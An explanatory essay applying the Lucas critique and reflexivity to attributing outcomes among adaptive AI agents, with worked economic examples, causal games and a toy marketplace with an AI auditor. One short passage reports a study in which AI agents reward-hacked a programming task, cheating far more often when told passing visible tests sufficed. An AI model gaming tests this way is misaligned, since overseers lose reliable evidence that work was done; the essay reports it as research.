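# The Lucas critique and reflexivity as barriers to attributing outcomes among adaptive AI agents

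## What it means to say that an AI agent caused an outcome

The Lucas critique, set out by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, holds that a relationship economists estimate under one set of government rules may fail when the rules change, because people change their behaviour too. Reflexivity is the investor George Soros's term for the two-way influence between a situation and its participants' beliefs about it. Both ideas now bear on AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that act towards a goal with little step-by-step supervision. Companies increasingly use these agents to bargain, trade and share work with other agents, and people then want to know which agent was responsible for a good or bad result. If Lucas and Soros were right, records of how the agents behaved in the past may be a poor guide to which one was responsible.

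### Attribution and the missing half of the comparison

Attribution is a claim that an AI system, or a change to it, caused some part of an outcome. Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to an AI agent and its costs fall by 8%. The agent may not have caused the fall, since suppliers may have cut their prices for unrelated reasons. Crediting the agent requires comparing what the firm paid with what it would have paid over the same months without the agent. Nobody can observe this second amount, called the counterfactual, because the firm used the agent during those months.

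Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, give the standard notation. Each unit *i* (a person, say, or a firm) has two potential outcomes: Y₁(i) with the treatment and Y₀(i) without it. The effect on that unit is Y₁(i) − Y₀(i). The outcome that a researcher gets to see is

Y(i) = T(i) · Y₁(i) + (1 − T(i)) · Y₀(i)

where T(i) is 1 for a treated unit and 0 for an untreated one. One of the two terms is always zero, so every row of the data holds one potential outcome and a gap where the other should be. Collecting more data adds rows, each with its own gap.

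Randomised experiments get round this problem for averages, but not for individual units. If a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, the two groups differ on average only in the treatment, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. In records of what people chose to do, the groups may also differ in other ways. Hardt and Recht point out that even if 18-year-old drivers have fewer accidents than 16-year-olds, raising the driving age might achieve little, since the older drivers may be safer only because they have been driving longer.

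A further condition, and the most important one for interacting agents, is that the treatment one unit receives must not change the effect of treatment on any other unit. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It is reasonable for most pills but implausible for agents that negotiate with each other. If each of ten agents could run on either of two models, any one agent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, potential outcomes instead of two, and the effect of upgrading agent A has no single value unless we specify which models the other nine are running.

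Anthropic's *Project Deal* shows the problem on a small scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran four parallel versions of a marketplace in which each participant had a Claude agent to buy and sell belongings for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, every agent in two of the markets ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, while in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus agents received $24.18 on average when selling to Haiku agents and $18.63 when selling to other Opus agents. Prices in the all-Opus markets would therefore be a bad forecast of what an Opus seller earns once some buyers switch to Haiku. These averages cover only completed deals, and different pairs may have traded different goods, so bargaining skill may not account for the whole $5.55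 difference.

Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who receives an answer from one agent that relied on a second, which relied on a third and a fourth. The user sees only the first agent, but a market that rewards useful work has to trace credit through all four. The paper calls such systems "deeply non-stationary" because each agent's behaviour can influence that of the others, and notes that possibly no single party can see the state of the whole system.

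### Decision rules, regimes and the word "policy"

In Project Deal, the seller faced a different counterpart. The case is harder when the seller also starts to bargain differently as a result.

A decision rule maps what an agent observes to what it does. A regime is the set of rules and expectations about others' behaviour under which agents chose their decision rules. In a marketplace, the regime includes the fee schedule and every seller's expectation that buyers will haggle.

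The word "policy" is ambiguous here. Economists use it for a rule that an authority sets, such as a tax or an interest-rate target. Machine-learning researchers use it for the agent's own behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (2022), for instance, defines a policy as the collection of decision rules for all of a player's decisions. The two meanings are nearly opposite in this subject, because a policy in the second sense is an agent's response to policies in the first. Below, "policy" on its own has the economists' meaning.

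The terms "post-policy effect" and "pre-policy effect" use "policy" in the machine-learning sense of an agent's decision rule. A post-policy effect is the effect of a change imposed after agents have fixed their decision rules, so they cannot adapt to it. A pre-policy effect is the effect of a change that agents know about before they choose their decision rules, so it includes their adaptation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a worker and a firm's automated hiring system. The worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The hiring system then decides whether to offer a job, knowing whether the worker went to university but not whether they are hard-working. The worker gains 5 points from getting a job and loses points by going to university, 1 if hard-working and 2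 if lazy.

An equilibrium is a pair of decision rules that neither side would gain by changing alone. In one equilibrium of this game, hard-working people go to university half the time and lazy people never go. The system hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. The worker's average payoff is 4.

Now suppose an authority hands out university places by lottery, so that half of all workers go whatever their temperament.

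- If the hiring system keeps its old rule, graduates average 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points and non-graduates average 0.8 × 5 = 4. The overall average is 3.75, so the lottery has cost workers a quarter of a point.
- If the firm knows about the lottery before the system settles on a rule, a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. The system's best response is to hire everyone, and the average payoff rises to 4.25. The lottery has gained workers a quarter of a point.

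Hammond and colleagues compute the 4.25, and the 3.75 follows from the same payoffs. The effect of the same lottery changes sign depending on whether the hiring system can adapt. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which nobody goes to university, and starting from those would give different numbers. A causal question about interacting agents can therefore have more than one answer even when the analyst knows every payoff.

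Project Deal measured something closer to a post-policy effect, because participants did not know at first that some of them had weaker agents and so had no reason to rewrite their agents' instructions to compensate. If they had known, the price gap might have been smaller.

In the old hiring records, graduates got jobs 100% of the time and other applicants 80% of the time. That 20-point gap is a reduced-form relationship, meaning a statistical relationship between observed variables that an analyst estimates without modelling the choices that produced it. The gap accurately describes the old regime, but it disappears under a lottery that the firm knows about. A quantity is policy-invariant if it stays the same when the regime changes. In this example, the value of a job and the cost of a degree are policy-invariant, but the hiring gap is not.

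A small change of regime can also produce a large response. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 104 runs of a simulated economy in which populations of agents settled into one of a few stable patterns and stayed there. Raising one incentive by 8% had no measurable effect at one setting, while lowering the competing incentive by the same absolute amount produced the entire shift. The second comparison was exploratory, and all the runs used one artificial environment. Still, the results are a reason not to extrapolate linearly from past responses.

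### How AI agents adapt

Adaptation is a change in an agent's decision rule in response to its regime. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents the behaviour of an agent built on a language model as a probability distribution over its actions, given its task, a context *c* (the text the model is reading) and weights θ (the numbers that training produced). Changing either *c* or θ changes the decision rule. In practice, the rule changes in four ways. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

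| Channel | What changes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Information in context | The instructions, messages and results that the model reads during a task | Seconds to minutes |
| Stored memory | Notes or past attempts that the agent saves and reads back on later tasks | Minutes to days |
| Retraining | The model's weights | Hours for a small update, weeks or months for a new model |
| Replacement by the operator | The whole model or agent | Minutes to carry out, but often weeks or months until the operator has a reason to |

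The fastest way to change an agent's behavior is through its instructions, which requires no learning in the ordinary sense. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents working alone cheated on a programming task, but 30 of 68 (44%) did so when their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

Stored memory carries such changes from one task to the next. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most deployed agents run on frozen weights because continual updates are costly and complex. These agents can adapt only through what the model reads, including whatever the agent has saved. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat context and memory as one channel for this reason. When they let a small model reread its own earlier attempts in the same environment, its average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%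 under the best method, with no change to the weights. Adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. An auditor who concludes that an agent is unchanged because its model version is unchanged could therefore be badly wrong.

The results of retraining persist without taking up space in the context. But retraining costs more, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

Unlike the other channels, replacement doesn't require any individual agent to learn. Operators drop the agents that do badly and keep or copy the ones that do well, and the population's behaviour shifts. This resembles natural selection, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematically with learning that passes from one generation to the next. In the paper's model, selection among fixed behaviours can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start,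 and inherited learning removes that dependence on initial rarity. The model counts time in generations, so the result doesn't translate directly into months or years, but it suggests that replacement could be slow where good alternatives are scarce, even if operators can swap models quickly.

### Adaptation is not the same as drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to how people respond to an AI system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. An ageing population alters hospital data whichever model the hospital uses. But if a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may provide preventive care, and the prediction then changes the relationship between patient characteristics and readmission. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the first kind of change "intrinsic drift" and the second "performative drift", and notes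 that one system can show both.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the two into a single equation. If an organisation deploys model θ at time *t*, the data that follow come from the distribution

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

D(θ) is the part of the data distribution that responds to the deployed model, Pₜ is the part that changes regardless, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on Pₜ. At αₜ = 0 all change comes from the response to the model, and at αₜ = 1 none of it does. If the organisation deployed one model at a time, its history shows only the mixture, so without further assumptions a change in the data could have come from either part.

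An agent's effect includes only changes that would not have happened without it. If the firm's costs fell by 8% after it adopted a purchasing agent, but suppliers' prices would have dropped by 5% anyway, the agent caused only the remaining 3 percentage points. The agent might have saved 6 points in its first month, before the suppliers' own agents learned to hold out against it. In that case, they adapted only because the firm deployed the agent, so their adaptation is part of what the agent caused, and an estimate from the first month would be double the eventual effect. Comparing the firm with a similar one that buys from the same suppliers would account for the price drop that would have happened anyway. It might not account for the adaptation, since suppliers' agents that have learned to bargain harder may do so with both firms.

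### The claim in dispute

In its strong form, the claim is that historical data cannot support policy-invariant conclusions about what an AI system causes, because the agents in any data set had decision rules suited to the regime it came from. A new rule, or the wide deployment of a new system, gives those agents a reason to adapt, and the channels above allow them to do so. The measured effect therefore depends on the old decision rules, and more data from the same regime would only make the estimate of that effect more precise.

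Lucas's argument supports this claim for any estimate that leaves out how agents choose their decision rules. Soros's argument extends it, because beliefs about what a system causes, including those based on published estimates, can change what it later causes. Defenders of structural estimation reply that past data can support such claims if researchers use the data to estimate deep parameters (features such as preferences and costs that stay the same across regimes) and then derive the new behaviour from them. Other economists accept Lucas's logic but argue that the change in behaviour is often too small to invalidate the original estimate.

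## Lucas's argument that estimated relationships shift with policy

Until the end of the 1960s, US inflation tended to be higher in years when unemployment was lower, a pattern called the Phillips curve. The large statistical models that governments consulted implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that simulations with these models gave no useful information about what would happen if a government tried this.

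*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces Lucas's argument, published in 1976, to a conference in April 1973, whose organiser had asked for a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve. The 1973 working paper is essentially the same as the published text. US inflation then reached 12% in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9% a month later, a combination that the old curve could not explain. Goutsmedt and colleagues think Lucas's paper succeeded partly because it offered an explanation of that episode as well as a point about method.

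### The method under attack

The models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y(t) is the state of the economy in period *t* (output, prices, employment), x(t) is whatever acts on it from outside, including the government's choices, and ε(t) is a random shock. θ is a list of numbers that researchers estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. (It has nothing to do with the weights of an AI model, for which θ stood above.)

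To evaluate a tax cut, an analyst estimated θ from history, wrote down one path for x with the cut and one without it, ran the equation forward along both paths with the same θ, and compared the results. The analyst therefore computed a post-policy effect, in which everyone keeps behaving as before, whereas a government that announces its tax cut gets the pre-policy effect.

The two differ because θ summarises people's decision rules, and how much people choose to save or invest depends on the incomes, prices and taxes they expect. Holding θ fixed while policy changes means assuming that people keep the expectations they had under the old policy.

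Lucas's simplest example is a household whose income has always fluctuated. It has learned to treat any rise as partly temporary, so its spending responds gradually. Suppose the government promises it an extra $1,000 a year permanently. If the household believes the promise, it adjusts its spending at once, but an analyst using an equation estimated from its past spending will predict a gradual response. If the household discounts the future by 5% a year and, when it forecasts income, gives each past year 0.7 times the weight of the year after it, the analyst's prediction is about a third of the true response in the first year and 84% of it in the fifth. The error fades over time in this case, but it would persist if the supplement grew at a steady rate.

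### Policy as a rule

Lucas's replacement has two equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

G is the rule by which the authority responds to the state of the economy, and λ is the rule's parameters, such as how much a central bank raises interest rates for each extra point of inflation. η(t) covers random departures from the rule. A change of policy is now a change in λ. It alters the path of x, as before, but it also alters θ, because people choose their decision rules in view of λ. The researcher therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ), and data from a single regime give only one point on it.

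Lucas closes by reducing the paper to a syllogism:

1. The structure of an econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules.
2. Optimal decision rules vary systematically with the behaviour of the series that matter to the people deciding, such as the prices and taxes they have to forecast.
3. Therefore any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of the model.

The third line follows from the second only with an unstated premise, that the change in policy changes how those series behave. Most policies anyone would bother to simulate do change them, but "any" is too strong, because a reform that affects nothing people try to forecast would leave their decision rules unchanged.

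The first premise, however, is stronger than the conclusion needs. If people follow a rule of thumb and revise it when it starts to cost them money, θ will still shift. Optimality matters for predicting θ's new value. The same goes for rational expectations, the economist John Muth's hypothesis that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that the critique does not imply this hypothesis, although Lucas's paper encourages readers to treat the two as the same.

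The syllogism also doesn't establish how large the shifts are, and it would be valid even if every shift were trivial. Later researchers have tested whether the shifts are large in real data, with mixed results. Lucas's case for taking them seriously rests on his worked examples.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit cuts a firm's tax bill by a share of what it spends on equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such measures affect investment, using a method that treats every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a credit to bring investment forward in a slump, which happens only if firms expect the credit to end.

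Take a machine that costs $100 and a credit of 10%. Lucas uses a cost of capital of 0.14 a year and depreciation of 0.15. A firm that buys the machine and uses it for a year pays the price plus 14%, and still owns 85% of a machine at the end. What the remainder is worth depends on next year's credit, since nobody will pay more for used capacity than new capacity costs after the credit. Leaving the profits tax aside, the year's use costs the firm:

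| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Outlay with capital cost | Value left over | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| 10% | 10% | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% | None | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| None | 10% | $114.00 | $76.50 | $37.50 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost from $29.00 to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If firms know that the credit comes and goes every other year, the cost swings between $37.50 and $17.60, a difference of $19.90. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital firms want moves in proportion to this cost, so switching on a credit that everyone knows is temporary has almost seven times the effect that the standard method predicts.

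His general formula makes the effect of switching the credit on proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ is depreciation, q is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and p is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. For a permanent credit q is 0 and p is 1, which gives r + δ = 0.29. For the alternating credit q is 1 and p is 0, which gives 1.99. Lucas thought it more realistic to suppose a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. That makes q one fifth and p zero, the formula gives 1.31, and the ratio to the permanent case is about 4.5.

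Part of the sevenfold effect comes from firms delaying investment until the credit returns, which adds to the jump when it does. Of the $19.90, $8.50 is the extra cost of buying in a year when the credit is off but about to return. Averaged over the whole cycle, the same formula implies that desired capital rises by only half as much as under a permanent credit, because the credit is on half the time. An official who wants more investment this year would therefore judge the jump very differently from one who wants a larger capital stock.

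The exact ratios are uncertain because they assume that firms reach the capital stock they want within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic lag to lower the 4.5 somewhat, though he still thought the true stimulus could be several times the standard estimate. He gave no figure for the credit that Congress actually introduced in 1962, because that would have required knowing what rule firms believed the government was following, and the credit was too new for anyone to tell.

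### The Phillips curve

The second long example starts from sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own product immediately but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, producing more is worthwhile if demand for the product has gone up, but not if all prices have. The seller can only use past experience to guess how much of the rise comes from each cause.

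Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² the variance of individual prices around the general level. The best guess attributes a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise to the seller's own market. Averaging over all markets gives

output above trend = β × τ²/(σ² + τ²) × (price level − expected price level)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a relative price rise that they believe in.

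Suppose τ² is 4, σ² is 1 and β is 1, so the fraction is 0.8. If people expect 2% inflation and get 5%, output is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4% above trend. An analyst who plots several decades of such data will find a good straight line, with output above trend equal to 0.8 times inflation, minus 1.6. From this line, the analyst tells the government that permanent inflation of 5% will keep output 2.4% above trend. The government tries it, but once sellers expect 5%, the line shifts down with its slope still at 0.8, and the gain in output falls to zero.

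The slope also changes if policy becomes more erratic. If σ² rises from 1 to 16, the fraction falls to 4/20, or 0.2. The same three-point surprise now raises output by 0.6% instead of 2.4%, because sellers have learned that a higher price seldom reflects anything specific to their own product. Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable, since it depends on how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to vary with demand policy. β and τ² are therefore candidates for deep parameters, but the slope the analyst measured also depends on σ², which the government controls.

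The example also undermines the way economists had been testing for a permanent trade-off. They added up the estimated effects of current and past inflation on output and checked whether the total was zero. If half of each year's inflation carries over into the next, the total in this economy is 0.4, so the test would indicate a permanent trade-off even though the economy is constructed without one.

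### Good forecasts and slow adaptation

Lucas called the large models' success at forecasting a few quarters ahead unquestioned, but argued that it came from forecasters ignoring the official theory that θ is fixed. If θ were fixed, old data would be as useful as new, yet forecasters rarely used figures from before 1947. They refitted their equations often, and after a run of errors in one direction they adjusted the equation to cancel them. In effect, they treated θ as drifting. θ drifts little in one quarter, so short-term forecasts can be accurate, but over a long horizon the drift accumulates without limit. Forecasters can therefore have an excellent short-term record and still know nothing about a policy's long-run results.

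Lucas wrote that people would adapt slowly in most cases. If so, a simulation with the old θ should be roughly right for a while, and governments could plan a few quarters at a time. He still rejected this practical defence of the old method, for two reasons.

Some policies make θ jump immediately. Suppose a household spends $90 of its $100 disposable income, and the government announces a one-year tax surcharge of $10. The household knows that its long-run income has hardly changed, so it cuts its spending by only $1, to $89 out of $90. An analyst who still uses the old θ of 90% predicts $81. The error is largest in the first quarter, when the old θ was supposed to be reliable.

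His other reason is that even slow changes eventually do harm, which a planner who looks only a few quarters ahead leaves out of the calculation. In the inflation example, the government gets its 2.4% gain in the first year and less each year as expectations catch up, until it has higher inflation and no remaining gain. According to Lucas, the estimated Phillips curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

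The first reason seems decisive for measures that people know to be temporary. The second depends on how easily an authority can reverse its decision. If it can reverse a measure next quarter without loss, it may need only a forecast that is good for one quarter, and Lucas's argument does not rule out such a forecast. An authority that raises a country's inflation rate cannot reverse the decision that easily.

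### What can be rescued

Lucas's argument still leaves room for some policy evaluation. If the authority changes its rule openly and people understand the new one, their response has a pattern, and researchers have some hope of estimating θ(λ) from past data and predicting the response. Lucas thought that good quantitative assessments were possible for tax rules that respond automatically to the business cycle, provided the rules were stable and well understood. This requires the people affected and the researcher to share a view of what has to be forecast.

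A series of unannounced decisions with no pattern fails this condition. People discover such a policy gradually, perhaps only as extra noise, and nobody can say in advance how their behaviour will change. Lucas concluded that no existing or conceivable model could forecast the consequences. He allowed that official discretion might well produce better results than fixed rules, but argued that no one could show this from data. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must, in his words, "take the latter into their confidence".

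### Frisch, Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas said that little in the paper was new. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had criticized Jan Tinbergen's pioneering statistical models of the business cycle on similar grounds in 1938. As Goutsmedt and colleagues recount, Frisch distinguished autonomous relationships, which hold even when other parts of the economy change, from relationships that appear in the data only because several others happen to hold at once. He thought the relationships Tinbergen had found were not autonomous.

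Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph on probability in econometrics, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and gave it its best-known illustration. If a driver records a car's top speed at each throttle position on a flat, dry road, the resulting relationship will be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, still hold when the car changes. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, and denied that any formal procedure could identify the more autonomous of two equations, since that requires knowledge of the system itself.

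Haavelmo's economic example is closer to Lucas's argument. In a simplified economy, prices rise when firms borrow more than households save, and a higher interest rate narrows that gap. Suppose that for some years the banks raise their rate whenever borrowing exceeds saving. The data from those years will show an exact relationship in which prices rise fastest when interest rates are rising fastest. Haavelmo noted that this equation is useless for judging a different interest-rate policy, because it holds only while the banks keep setting rates in the same way. It is also misleading, because a reader would infer that raising rates pushes prices up, when in this economy it holds them down.

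In Haavelmo's example, only the banks' rule changes. Households and firms respond to interest rates and prices as before, so a researcher who knew their saving and borrowing equations could work out the effect of any new policy. Lucas added that those equations change too. For instance, Haavelmo's saving equation uses the current rate of price change to represent the rate people expect. How well current price changes predict future ones depends on how the banks behave, so a new banking rule would also change the saving equation.

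In 1953, Jacob Marschak asked when researchers need to know the underlying structure. If a government has used a policy before, and researchers can adjust for other changes in circumstances, they can predict its effects from what happened last time. They need the structure to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls Marschak's the clearest statement of this argument.

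Marschak's example was a new tax on a commodity. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2P units at price P and sellers offer 3P. The market settles at a price of 20 and a quantity of 60. No past data show the effect of a tax, but buyers respond to the price they pay, whatever the reason for it. With a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5P when sellers receive P, so the market settles where 100 − 3P = 3P. Sellers receive about 16.67, buyers pay 25, and the quantity falls to 50. The prediction works because past price changes show how buyers would respond to the tax. Where no past variation resembles the new policy, knowing the structure is not enough. Heckman's example is a random tax imposed on people who have never faced that kind of uncertainty.

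Not every question requires estimating the whole structure. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, uses the term Marschak's Maxim for the advice that researchers should estimate only the combinations of parameters their question depends on. For example, the demand curve is enough to work out what a price rise imposed from outside would cost consumers.

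The earlier economists Marschak and Tinbergen differed from Lucas mainly over how often policy changes the structure of the economy. Both knew this could happen but considered it uncommon. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that Marschak expected very few policy changes to have this effect, and that Tinbergen associated it with long-term reforms. Lucas considered it the normal result of any policy that people must take into account when they plan. Heckman describes Lucas's 1976 paper as an update of Marschak that adds uncertainty and expectations.

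### Goodhart's law

The Lucas critique overlaps with Goodhart's law, and people often cite the two together. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once an authority relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law concerns an indicator that someone has begun using to guide decisions, whereas Lucas's argument applies even without an indicator or target. The tax credit sets firms no number to hit, and the old estimates still fail. A regularity can also collapse when someone tries to use it for control, even if nobody adapts. If Haavelmo's banks tried to lower prices by cutting interest rates because of the equation in their data, the equation would break down even though every household and firm kept its old decision rule. The Phillips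 curve is an example of both problems, since governments tried to use the curve and people changed their expectations in response.

Goodhart's law implies that a relationship will probably fail, but not how far or in which direction. Under Lucas's argument, an economist with a model of how people choose their decision rules can sometimes calculate what will replace the old relationship, as with the Phillips curve whose slope falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

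## The same argument applied to AI agents

Lucas wrote about households and firms, but his argument applies to any decision-makers, human or not, whose behaviour depends on the rules they expect to face. Suppose AI agents send invoices for the sellers on an online marketplace, and another AI agent, the auditor, checks some of the invoices for overcharging. The marketplace's operator wants to know whether the auditor reduces overcharging.

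### An auditor that seems to achieve nothing

Each invoice is for $1,000, and a seller's agent can pad it by m per cent. Every point of padding brings in $10. If the auditor checks the invoice, the seller pays a fine of $40 per point. Padding also drives some customers away, at a cost of m²/2 dollars, which grows faster than the padding itself. If the agent expects the auditor to check a share *a* of all invoices, its expected gain is

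10m − 40am − m²/2

The agent gains from more padding until 10 − 40*a* − *m* = 0, so it does best by setting its padding at *m* = 10 − 40*a*, which falls to zero once the audit rate *a* reaches 0.25. At an audit rate of 0.2, the agent pads by 2%.

Now suppose that the actual audit rate varies from day to day between 0.15 and 0.25, depending on how much computing capacity the marketplace can spare. Sellers know only that it averages 0.2, so their agents pad by 2% every day. An analyst who regresses each day's padding on that day's audit rate finds a slope of zero, concludes that auditing has no effect, and recommends ending it. When the marketplace openly abolishes audits, the sellers' agents expect a rate of zero and raise their padding to 10%.

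Even a randomised experiment would not have helped. If the marketplace had set each day's audit rate by lottery, the analyst would still have found zero effect. That is the correct estimate of what happens if the auditor checks fewer invoices today and nobody knows, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the marketplace doesn't need an auditor.

Whether the regression predicts correctly depends on what the sellers knew. If the marketplace had published the rate every morning, padding would have been 4% on days with a rate of 0.15 and zero on days with a rate of 0.25. The regression slope would have been −40, which correctly predicts padding of 10% without audits. The data would have the same two columns in either case, and neither column records what the sellers could see.

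The amount of overcharging the auditor catches is also a poor measure of its worth. At a rate of 0.2, it catches an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points of padding per invoice, but at 0.25 it catches nothing because it has deterred all padding. It catches the most at a rate of 0.125, when sellers pad by 5%. Rewarding the auditor for the overcharging it catches would therefore push it towards a rate at which customers pay more than they do now.

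### Why the argument suits AI agents

Hardt and Recht apply Lucas's critique to machine learning, using the example of King William III's 1696 window tax. The number of windows in a house was a good guide to its owner's wealth, so the king taxed windows. People then bricked up their windows, which weakened the correlation. A model trained on past data can fail in the same way whenever someone acts on its predictions. Hardt and Recht add that modelling change over time does not by itself solve the problem, since the models Lucas criticised already did so.

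There are reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI agents than with the people who adapted to the window tax. The objection to Lucas that real households don't optimise applies less to AI agents, because developers train them to score well on an objective and operators choose between them by results. An operator therefore has a reason to change an agent that keeps padding its invoices by 2% after the fines have stopped. An agent built on a language model can also read the announcement that audits have ended and act on it in its next invoice.

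Economists who build simulations already rely on AI agents adapting to changes in their environment. In a traditional agent-based model, the researcher writes fixed rules of behaviour for many simulated people. *ADAGE* (2025) notes that fixed rules expose such models to the Lucas critique. Its agents instead learn rules that depend on features of their environment, and an outer layer of the program changes those features. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that simulated people built on language models are less open to the critique because they can reason about a new environment. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models to simulate taxpayers and a tax planner, describes the AI agents that now book flights and trade cryptocurrencies as adapting to the incentives of the digital economy.

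If these researchers are right, the flexibility that makes AI agents useful for simulating a new policy also makes records of their past behaviour a poor guide to the policy's effects. Their papers are weaker evidence about deployed agents, because agents in a simulation designed to adapt may adapt differently from real ones.

Some policies for human economies have precedents, but a large population of AI agents may have none. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that large-scale deployment of capable AI creates strategic situations that have never existed. A system's behavior at scale, among adaptive agents who know about it, is therefore "unobservable by construction". Researchers usually make the problem tractable by treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, which assumes that they don't adapt. The paper's argument is convincing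 for data from before deployment, but it goes too far if it also covers trials. The marketplace could openly abolish audits for one group of sellers and see what they do, at least if those sellers have little effect on the rest.

### Decision rules as variables

The audit example is simple enough to solve by hand. For more complicated cases, Hammond and colleagues developed causal games, which combine game theory with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. A causal game has three types of variable:

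- chance variables, whose probabilities the modeller specifies
- decision variables, which have no probabilities until an agent adopts a decision rule
- utility variables, which are the agents' payoffs.

Once every agent has a decision rule, the game becomes an ordinary causal model.

In the marketplace, the day's audit rate is a chance variable, the padding is a decision and the seller's gain is a utility. Arrows run from the audit rate and the padding to the gain, but none runs from the audit rate to the padding, because the seller's agent cannot see the rate when it writes the invoice. So far, the diagram is consistent with the regression.

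A mechanised graph adds a second layer. Every variable in the first layer gets a new parent that determines how it behaves. For the day's audit rate, the parent is the distribution from which the daily rates come. For the gain, it is the schedule of prices and fines. For the padding, it is the seller's decision rule. Agents choose their decision rules in view of the rest of the game, so arrows can run into a decision rule from the other items in the second layer. The marketplace now contains the chain

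distribution of audit rates → seller's decision rule → padding

The first arrow does the same work as Lucas's θ(λ), and data from a single regime contain no trace of it.

A post-policy effect comes from changing a variable in the first layer. If the auditor secretly checks nothing today, the second layer stays the same, so the seller's agent still pads by 2% and the effect on padding is 0. A pre-policy effect comes from changing the second layer. If the marketplace openly changes the distribution so that the rate is always zero, the decision rule responds and padding rises from 2% to 10%, an effect of 8 percentage points. To compute a post-policy effect, the analyst solves the original game and then alters the outcome, whereas computing a pre-policy effect requires altering the game before solving it.

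Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on what agents know, not on the order of events. If the marketplace had secretly stopped auditing a month ago and sellers had not found out, the effect would still be post-policy.

To solve the game, the modeller has to specify how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues do this with rationality relations, which list the decision rules an agent might adopt in each possible game. Usually these are the agent's best responses to everyone else, but a modeller can also allow rules that are close to the best. A relation may allow several decision rules, which is why the effect of the university lottery depended on the starting equilibrium.

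Past data may also not be enough to determine post-policy effects, where nobody adapts to the change. Suppose the hiring game is in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, and an authority secretly sends a worker there. The worker averages 3.5 points if the system's rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if its rule is to reject them. Both rules are consistent with the equilibrium, and past records don't show which one the system follows because no graduate has ever applied.

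Many methods in causal machine learning rule out arrows into the second layer by assuming that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. *Discovering Agents* gives the classic example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. A seller's decision rule, by contrast, changes when the distribution of audit rates does. The paper concludes that methods built on this assumption suit only systems in which no agents help generate the data.

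Hammond and colleagues apply their framework to home insurance in the UK, where firms attracted new customers with low prices and raised them at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed banning different prices for new and existing customers. Insurers would know about the ban before deploying their pricing algorithms, so its effect is pre-policy. In the model, the ban limits which decision rules insurers can choose. The regulator expected that customers who switch insurers would pay more. An analyst who assumed everyone would get the old introductory prices would miss this, because insurers could afford those prices only by charging more later.

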